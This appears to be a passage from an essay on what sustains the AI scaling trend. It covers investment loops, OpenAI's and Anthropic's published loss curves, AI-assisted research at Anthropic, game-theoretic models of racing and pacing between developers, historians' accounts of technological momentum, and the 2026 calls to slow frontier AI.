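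Suppliers then plan around these promises. The cloud company Oracle reported in September 2025 that customers had signed contracts to pay it \$455 billion in future, up from \$138 billion three months earlier. Most of the increase reportedly came from OpenAI. Power contracts last even longer. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner closed in 2019 and will restart to supply Microsoft.

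A company that loses faith in scaling still has to honour such contracts, so they can sustain the trend for some time afterwards. But a supplier can collect only what its customer can pay. In 1999, Silicon Valley Group's customers quickly left it with a half-finished machine, and Oracle would be in a similar position if OpenAI's revenue fell far short.

### From forecast to funding

OpenAI's early history shows the loop from forecast to funding to result fairly clearly. In May 2018 its researchers reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. The following March OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take investors' money, saying it would need to spend billions on computing and staff. Microsoft invested \$1 billion that July. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published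 their scaling laws. Four months later OpenAI reported on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Its loss stayed close to the predicted curve over a further hundredfold range of compute, which gave investors a reason to pay for the next model.

The argument later appeared openly in fundraising documents. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained an investor pitch from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic planned to spend \$1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and argued that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Merton's depositors, who expected latecomers to get nothing, reasoned similarly.

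Altman gave the most explicit version of this argument in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and cited scaling laws as evidence that spending brings predictable gains. That alone is a poor argument for investing, since each equal step in intelligence costs several times as much as the one before. But Altman added that the economic value of each step rises even faster, and concluded that there was no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. The scaling experiments support the premise that loss falls predictably as resources grow, but they did not measure economic value.

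Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated a roughly threefold yearly increase in both compute and efficiency, and wrote that his forecast required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He then started an investment fund based on these views, which managed more than \$1.5 billion within about a year. The trend line was the reason for these investments, although the fund mostly trades shares and pays for little computing directly.

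These documents prove that people used the forecasts to ask for money. They are weaker evidence that the forecasts persuaded anyone, because investors had other reasons to spend. One was demand, since hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by 2025. Another was competition. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk for Google than overinvesting. A manager who reasons this way can justify spending without believing the forecasts, as long as they expect competitors to keep spending.

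Expectations helped make the compute available, and so helped determine when a model of a given size appeared, but they did not create the scaling relation.

### OpenAI's loss record

Until November 2026 outsiders could not compare this spending with the loss of the leading models, because developers kept the figures secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), then published the loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent.

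Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall faster. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is between four and ten depending on how the lines are fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish report on METR's work.

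Under standard scaling laws, steadily growing compute would not produce such an acceleration. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, effective compute would have grown about 1.6-fold a year in the slow period and roughly 40-fold a year in the fast one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the right exponent for its code, so these numbers give only a rough idea of the size of the change.

Spending alone does not easily explain the record of AI progress. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, investment in AI soared between 2023 and 2025, yet loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Loss then fell much faster than any plausible rise in spending would explain.

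One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers' improvements and its supply of chips accumulated, then solved the problem around March 2026 and used them all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of that time as two years of research coming to fruition together. The poster does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat.

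A rough calculation makes it more plausible. If OpenAI's compute had grown 2.5-fold a year from GPT-4 onwards, with the exponent of 0.05 and no gain in efficiency, the loss would have fallen by 4.5 per cent a year, from 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.77 in November 2026. That is close to OpenAI's actual loss at that date. On these assumptions, the long stall is the strange part of the record, and the steep drop mostly makes up for it. If so, the loss should soon start falling more slowly again. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research, the steep drop may continue or become steeper.

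The curve might also be partly an artefact, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. Newer models train on more code, which would help them predict a sample of code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 other models, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Results on code, web pages and other text agreed closely, which is reassuring about the choice of text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka identifies a more basic gap and would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

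### What compute and algorithms each contributed

Anthropic responded to OpenAI twelve days later, when Kaplan, now its chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had not stalled beforehand. The two companies used different text, so their losses are not directly comparable.

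Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent growth in capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$. A model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would therefore have used about five times as much compute as GPT-4. If loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.05, that increase lowers the loss by only 8 per cent.

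Money still matters. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since algorithms come out of experiments. McCandlish's figure is for single training runs, and a company pays for a great many experiments before each one. The trend depends less on ever larger final runs, and more on continued funding for a research organization, than the scaling equations alone suggest.

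Pretraining loss also misses the gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov's data on open-weight models show the same pattern more systematically. Among models with equal loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly gain of the best open-weight models.

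This helps explain why capability scores rose so evenly while the loss fell unevenly. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best score rose from about 145 in March 2025 to about 159 in March 2026. METR finds no break in that index or its own that matches the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that OpenAI's progress shifted between this skill and pretraining. They offer this only as a hypothesis. But AI developers whose pretraining had stalled did find another way to make models more capable, much as chip makers kept printing finer lines while extreme ultraviolet machines were late.

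### Whether anyone had set the pace

Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone had targeted the 2026 fall in loss. Competitors could not have aimed at OpenAI's figures, because they had never seen them. The industry also had no table like those in the chip roadmap, listing a loss for each year and the abilities that would come with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

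OpenAI did set dates for abilities. In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals. The first was an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and the second was a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like Neil Lincoln, who aimed for a tenfold gain, Altman started from the result he wanted and left the engineers to work out how to reach it. The goals may have pushed them to repair pretraining, but OpenAI had large bills to pay and would have wanted better models anyway.

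The published curves could now become targets. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks many advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. He published the record to help developers agree on limits, but concedes that it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Carver Mead's audiences were in much the same position when they looked at Moore's plots. A rival who learns that a loss of 0.76 is possible, and roughly what a model can do at that level, can make a stronger case for the next budget.

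### AI systems as researchers

Until recently, keeping such a trend going meant hiring more people, as chip makers did. AI developers can now assign part of the research to the systems they are developing.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried out each kind. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated the work was, and rated none of it as fully autonomous. A model's ratings of its own role are imperfect evidence, but the rise is too steep for a modest bias to explain.

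Automating many tasks may not speed up a company's progress if those tasks were not holding it back. METR spent eleven weeks examining the effect on the pace of progress at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), it estimated that the models' benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that help from AI added about 70 per cent to the old pace.

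That share is largely a matter of judgement. METR had no decisive evidence for it, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. In informal polls, some employees guessed that AI was speeding up the work as much as twelvefold, but METR gave those answers little weight. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that including models from other companies lowers the estimate of the acceleration to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

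The formula for chip research, $g = kSA^{-\beta}$, shows what could follow if $S$ is research effort on AI and $A$ is the level that AI has reached. Suppose now that better AI systems add to the research effort, so that $S = sA^{\sigma}$. Then

$$g = ksA^{\sigma-\beta}$$

If $\sigma$ is larger than $\beta$, each advance helps the research more than it raises the difficulty of the next step, and progress speeds up even if the company hires nobody. If $\sigma$ is smaller, progress still slows down. Nobody has published good estimates of either number for AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. This suggests that $\sigma$ is larger for now, but it is weak evidence about later years.

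AI systems that do research would make the trend less dependent on persuading people. Draper had to train and win over a generation of officers, and chip makers needed hundreds of volunteers to write their roadmap. An AI system doesn't have to believe in scaling to run an experiment, but it does need chips and electricity, and someone at the company decides whether it gets them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the company expects its figures would shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Anthropic's managers evidently think decisions can change the pace.

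### Forecasts as claims to authority

Some critics think the forecasts matter most because they give power to the people who make them. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Barkett borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginary" from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim. It means a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions promote until it seems inevitable.

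Barkett finds that the two essays use the same rhetoric. Both authors deny being prophets but still predict the future. They present advanced AI as the next stage of history, and they concede some risks but remain optimistic. Neither advertises his company, but both describe a future that depends on firms like theirs. They hardly consider a slower pace or development under other institutions. Drawing on van Lente's work on promises, Barkett also argues that such visions attract the investment and talent that make them more likely to come true.

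This fits the fundraising documents well. It is less convincing as an account of what readers believed, since Barkett analysed only the two texts and acknowledges that this method cannot show how audiences responded. The essays also did not rule out the alternative permanently, since by September 2026 Amodei himself was calling for a coordinated slowdown.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures and found strong evidence that it had on three. Models that reason at length before answering had improved two to three times as fast as other models. These gains are real, since no essay could have produced those scores or the new results in mathematics. They are compatible with Barkett's argument, because a correct forecast can also give its author authority, and probably gives more than a false one.

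Epoch AI's results also show the influence of developers' choices. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, and developers had deliberately tried to improve their models' performance in them. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which tests unusual machine-learning problems and allows five attempts and no outside tools. The fourth measure has a short record, but the difference is what one would expect if models improve fastest where companies direct their training.

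A more damaging criticism concerns how far people extend the curves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) accepts that the systems are impressive but compares extrapolated trends with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. One popular extrapolation implied that by September 2026 the best models would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person almost 27 hours. On the companies' own research work, the equivalent task length was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison is not entirely fair, because real assignments are vaguer than test questions and some may be impossible. Anthropic, which might be ahead, had not published comparable data. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold matters a great deal to anyone who has signed a 20-year power contract based on the extrapolation.

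## Why a trend that people sustain can escape every one of them

A technological trajectory continues only while people keep designing, building and paying. Together they could stop it, but it can still be beyond the control of each person who takes part. A traffic jam works the same way. It consists entirely of things that drivers do, and they could clear it if they all moved off together, but no single driver can clear it by driving differently. Someone who says they can't stop a trend they help sustain is therefore not necessarily making excuses.

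### Believing that nobody else will stop

Many people who disliked the growing accuracy of missiles never opposed it, because they assumed no arms control agreement could stop it. MacKenzie thinks their failure to oppose it helped make it possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opponent of a weapon counts stopping it as a gain of 100 and the effort of a campaign as a loss of 5. Campaigning makes sense if the chance of success is above 5 per cent. If every opponent puts the chance at 1 per cent, nobody campaigns and the weapon goes ahead. That seems to confirm the estimate, although nobody has learned what a campaign would have achieved. The estimate may still have been correct, in which case the opponents were sensible to save their effort. But the fairly close Senate vote of June 1974 suggests that the odds were better than those who kept quiet assumed.

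The people who ran the chip industry were in a similar position, although they liked the trend. Cyrus Mody argues in IEEE Spectrum that even chief executives of chip companies and managers of the industry's roadmap have little power over Moore's law, because each believes that collaborators and competitors will stick to it. Everyone takes the steps that keep the law going but experiences it as imposed from outside.

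The missile opponents sustained their trend by doing nothing and the chip executives sustained theirs by working hard, but both groups acted on a belief about what others would do. What each person stood to gain by acting alone determines whether a change in that belief would have freed them from the trend.

### Two games between two developers

Two hypothetical AI companies must each choose whether to pace (limit how fast their models improve) or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for a company by its own standards.

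| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pace | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both companies race | 2 each | 2 each |
| A company paces while the other races | 0 | 0 |
| A company races while the other paces | 3 | 5 |

In both games, the companies do better if both pace than if both race, and a company that expects its rival to race should race too, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0. So an observer who sees two companies racing, and hears each explain that it has to because the other is, can't tell which game they are in. To tell, the observer would have to know what a company would do if it trusted its rival to pace.

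Let $p$ be the probability that the rival paces. In the assurance game, pacing gives $4p$ on average and racing gives $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. Pacing is better when

$$4p > 2 + p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If the rival is equally likely to pace or race, pacing gives an expected payoff of 2 and racing gives 2.5. So two companies that would both much rather pace can race indefinitely if neither is sure enough that the other will pace. This can happen even if each knows that the other wants to pace, since each may worry that the other doesn't know the same about it.

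In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives $5p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 3p$. Pacing would be better only if $4p > 2 + 3p$, which requires $p > 2$, and no probability exceeds 1. Even if a company is certain its rival will pace, it gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing, so reassurance has no effect.

So a change in expectations can end a trend that works like an assurance game, but ending one that works like a prisoner's dilemma takes changed payoffs or some form of enforcement. A fine of 2 for racing while the other company paces would cut that payoff from 5 to 3 and produce the assurance game, in which the companies would still have to trust each other. A fine of more than 2 for all racing would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did.

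Promises may not be enough even in the assurance game. A company that secretly intends to race gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if the rival doesn't, so it too would like to persuade the rival to pace. A promise is therefore weak evidence of what a company intends. Cancelling an order for chips is stronger evidence, because it would hurt a company that meant to race.

Chip making looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, because a firm with denser chips could take its rivals' customers even if it trusted those rivals to hold back. If so, Mody's executives had a stronger reason to keep up than their beliefs about each other. Even if those beliefs had changed and the next generation of chips had become less urgent, it would have been just as profitable.

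Companies also meet the same rivals repeatedly, which lets them enforce restraint themselves. Suppose that both pace until one breaks the arrangement, and that both race forever afterwards. A company values each quarter's result at a fraction $d$ of the previous quarter's, and its rival takes $k$ quarters to discover a breach. Breaking the arrangement brings 5 instead of 4 for $k$ quarters and then 2 instead of 4. It doesn't pay as long as

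$$d^{\,k} \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With $d = 0.9$, the arrangement survives a delay of up to ten quarters. A company that thinks the contest may end soon will care much less about later quarters, and with $d = 0.7$ the arrangement survives a delay of at most three. So two rivals who would never pace in a single round can do so for years, if each finds out quickly enough what the other is doing.

### When a disaster would hit both

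The prisoner's dilemma above leaves out something that many people in AI worry about, which is that a race could end in a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose that if either company races, both suffer an expected loss $K$ on top of the other payoffs. Pacing is then better when

$$4p - K(1-p) > 5p + 2(1-p) - K, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{2}{K+1}$$

With $K = 2$ the threshold is two-thirds, as in the assurance game, and with $K = 9$ it falls to one-fifth. Enough fear of a shared disaster therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. In this version, no amount of fear removes the trust problem, because a company that is sure its rival will race suffers the loss whether or not it races, so it might as well race too. That would change only if a second racer added to the danger.

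This is the main disagreement in the literature on AI races. The case for racing usually treats competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that description. The case for a national race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to start a war first, and the winner may lose control of what it has built. This argument works against anyone who holds both assumptions, but it is weaker against someone who wants to race for ordinary commercial reasons.

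Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when self-interested firms would pace without any government. In their model two firms choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's at rate $\beta$. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, slower than the maximum. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Let $\lambda$ be the constant risk that would make racing exactly as valuable as it really is. Then:

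- if $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not;
- if $\lambda$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are equilibria;
- if $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms at all times is not.

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own. In one of their examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace. But if a slightly leading firm slows down while its rival catches up and keeps racing, it ends with 0.3396 units of profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have made by racing. That small loss is enough to make it race. If the rival would pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to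 permanent pacing. The leader cannot bring about the better outcome alone, because the benefit of slowing down depends on what the rival does next.

Faster safety research favours pacing in this model but doesn't guarantee it. When the risk grows in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms. The firms also count only their own lost profits, and would pace more readily if they cared about anyone else's losses. But the model also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need the newest models to make progress on safety, a slowdown would help less than the model implies.

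*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries, one of which may be ahead. It assumes that a racing country accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be, both may pause, both may race, or they may face an assurance game. The leader may also want to pause while the laggard takes the chance to race, an outcome that symmetrical games can't produce. Reassuring the leader is then useless, because it is right to expect the laggard to race. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are almost level.

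Beliefs also matter in their model because a government's own payoffs change if it comes to think a catastrophe would be worse, whatever it expects its rival to do. Roussel and colleagues argue that this is happening, and cite open letters, expert statements and opinion polls. These are good evidence of what researchers and the public think, but weaker evidence of what the people who would have to order a pause think. Two of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized some of the letters.

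According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do, but firms that cannot properly observe their rivals end up in a war of attrition. Each keeps going at growing risk in the hope that the other will give up first, even if both sincerely want to stop.

### Momentum, autonomous technology and selection

These games concern what people expect and want when they choose. Other forces keep a trend going after people have changed their minds. One is momentum, the weight of habits and sunk costs. Thomas Hughes introduced the idea in his history of electric power, *Networks of Power* (1983), according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020). *Momentum* explains that a large system gains momentum by absorbing its surroundings as it grows. A supplier or regulator that was once independent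 of the power system, and could have refused it, comes to depend on it.

In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes also describes how improvement creates work for the next inventor, using the ship's compass as an example. Shipbuilders changed from wood to iron and installed electric motors, and the magnetism of both disturbed the compass. Longer-range guns made errors in direction more serious. Elmer Sperry and other inventors solved the problem with the gyrocompass, which is unaffected by magnetism. People had improved the hull, electrical systems and guns for separate reasons, and these changes made the compass inadequate without anyone having decided that navigation needed reform.

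Momentum can also hold a technology back. Early in the twentieth century, London had 65 electricity companies using ten different frequencies, while Chicago had a single cheap system. Hughes found that British engineers were as capable as American ones, and attributed the difference to laws that confined power supply to the boundaries of old local governments. The engineers objected to those boundaries but had to work within them.

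MacKenzie would accept nearly all of this. His account of trajectories includes interests and routines as well as beliefs, and Hughes praised his missile study for showing how technology and strategy shaped each other. He and Hughes differ in emphasis. An expectation can collapse within months, as confidence in 157-nanometre lithography did, but a company that stops believing in its power stations still owns them and owes money on them. Momentum slows change but doesn't prevent it forever. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting add later phases to Hughes's scheme, in which people rebuild mature systems, fight over them or let them decay.

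The political theorist Langdon Winner took the feeling of helplessness more seriously than most. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he pointed out that writers on industrialization describe it both as a process that sweeps across the world and that nobody can reverse, and as the result of inventors, managers and governments freely choosing what to build. Treating words like "industrialization" as shorthand for many separate choices doesn't reconcile these descriptions, because the same writers insist that the process has a force beyond anyone's will.

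A trend can seem to have a force of its own partly because people describe it badly. The historian Henry Adams explained the soaring use of coal with a law of acceleration. Winner argued that a growing American population, more industrial cities and a shrinking frontier explained it better. But Winner also thought that choice can become too narrow to count as control. He wrote of an "odd freedom" in which people can choose only "the next step in the logic of technical expansion". In 1995, a chip engineer could choose among several ways of printing finer lines, but nobody asked engineers whether to print finer lines at all.

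Winner and MacKenzie both deny that technology moves itself, and both ask why people act as though it did. MacKenzie answers that each person expects the others to continue. Winner suspects that people who live with constant technical change lose the ability to want anything else. His explanation is harder to test, and it fits badly with the case of airliners, whose buyers gave up on greater speed when fuel costs made it unattractive.

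In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that needs no shared belief. He argued that military and economic competition limits which ways of organizing technology can survive. Countries and firms that adopt what makes them richer or stronger displace those that do not, or force them to copy. Suppose a technique lets its users grow 5 per cent a year faster than others, and they start with a tenth of an industry. After 90 years they have nine-tenths of it, even if no firm ever switches technique. With a 20 per cent annual advantage, this takes 24 years.

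Winner cites nineteenth-century China, which opposed modern technology, and says such opposition lasted until a colonial power or an upheaval at home overcame it. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, analyze more than 90,000 observations of 20 technologies and find that countries adopt technology faster when competition between states is stronger. They attribute this to leaders wanting to avoid being open to attack or coercion. But most countries adopt technologies invented elsewhere, and the pressure to copy a working technology may be much stronger than the pressure to invent the next one.

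Dafoe thinks that determinism and its critics can both be right, at different scales. Up close, Draper's laboratory and the Navy's planners made real choices, but over centuries and across continents, countries that kept refusing useful weapons tended to lose their independence. MacKenzie mostly studies the smaller scale, but he also accepts that competition selects among choices. The historian David Noble had argued that American manufacturers automated machine tools mainly to gain control over their workers, even at the expense of profit. MacKenzie objected that a firm that did this would shrink or fail unless something protected it. He noted that Japanese competitors later overtook much of the American industry, which military funding had shielded for a time.

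The dispute between them is therefore about speed and detail. Selection over decades can explain why no great power gave up on missiles. It is far too slow to explain why chip makers brought out a new process every three years, since most firms that fell behind had time to see what was coming and respond. A firm that invests because it fears elimination is acting on an expectation about its rivals, even though competition causes the fear. Competition also doesn't determine what counts as an advantage. The Navy, for example, turned down star sighting for Poseidon without suffering for it.

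### Inevitability as an excuse

All these explanations are convenient for people who want to keep racing, because they can't be blamed for continuing if nobody can stop. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with an observation by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that the belief that technology drives history has real consequences when influential people hold it.

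Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to separate the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. Even without a race, the talk could encourage developers to neglect safety and governments to prepare for conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. They hoped describing AI development differently would encourage cooperation.

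Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He called the story a dangerous fiction, partly because it could be self-fulfilling. China may not be racing now, but it may feel compelled to if Americans keep saying there is a race.

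Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, reports that China's main plan for using AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. It also reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about \$2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put \$13 billion into OpenAI. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. There is also a small sign that the prophecy is fulfilling itself. In 2025 the American government published an AI plan whose first line declares a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety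 measures.

The evidence suggests that Americans have often described a possible race as one already under way, but calling the whole race a "fiction" goes too far. The heads of several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. Soon after an open letter called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, critics of the ban could point to Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence and investments of more than \$53 billion. A government can also change its plans without announcing it.

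A trap can be real even when the people describing it profit from doing so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the race with China largely a fiction but says there is a race to AGI, mainly between American companies. If everyone in Washington stopped believing in a race with China, those companies would still compete for the same customers, researchers and investors.

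The games also show the limits of the excuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company can fairly say that slowing down alone would do it great harm and change little. It cannot use the same argument against a rule that would slow its competitors too, because such a rule would let it slow down without falling behind them. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The campaign warned that the bill would let China take the lead. That argument depends on the race with China, the part of the story with the weakest evidence. In an assurance game the excuse is weaker still, since a leading company can offer to slow down if others do and let them check that it has.

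### Few developers, visible conduct and chokepoints

The number of developers partly determines how hard it is to escape. Suppose the assurance game has $n$ players and a single racer spoils the result for everyone who paces. If each other player independently paces with probability $p$, pacing is the better choice only when $p^{\,n-1} > \tfrac{2}{3}$.

| Number of developers | Confidence needed in each of the others |
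|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 96% |

Real developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, and a small company far behind the leaders may not affect the outcome. The direction of the effect still holds. Roussel and colleagues include only two players because, they argue, computing power and talent are extremely concentrated. Such concentration can disappear, as it did in hard disks when smaller competitors forced IBM to speed up.

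Visible conduct helps because rivals can retaliate only if they know that something has happened. Fudenberg and Koh extend their analysis to firms that hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. At intermediate levels of risk, joint pacing survives only if that delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At high risk, pacing survives any delay. Missile designers had to test their work in flights that the other side could watch, whereas an AI company can train and use a model internally for months without outsiders knowing.

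*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists further obstacles: no world authority can enforce an agreement, developers can train models in secret, anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, and people may not recognize a dangerous ability until it exists. These obstacles all apply to software, but they apply less to the equipment needed to train the largest models, which fills whole buildings and uses as much electricity as a city.

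Equipment supply chains also have chokepoints, where everyone depends on one or a few suppliers. Many components of digital infrastructure are so specialized that few companies make them, as the Bennett School (2026) notes. Advanced chips are the clearest case, since only ASML makes the machines that print their finest layers. A chokepoint can change the game's payoffs from outside. If a developer that breaks an agreement loses its supply of new chips, racing alone may no longer be worth 5, and the other developers need less trust in one another.

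Governments have so far used this power mainly to try to get ahead of their rivals. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to Transformer, and officials came to see the policy as a way to keep China from reaching AGI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that cutting China off would encourage it to build its own chips. If he was right, controls on only one side gradually destroy the chokepoint that could be used to enforce a later agreement on both. The controls also do nothing to slow American companies, which still buy the same chips and race one another.

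## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

Export controls slow developers in one country. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began asking for a way to slow every developer, including themselves. They call this "pacing the frontier", where the frontier is the most capable AI systems. Their proposals test MacKenzie's idea in practice, because the people asking for a slower pace are the ones who keep the trend going.

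### From a staff statement to a chief executive's plan

In June Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company gave few details. It cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

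At the end of July, employees of several AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It doesn't ask any company to slow down.

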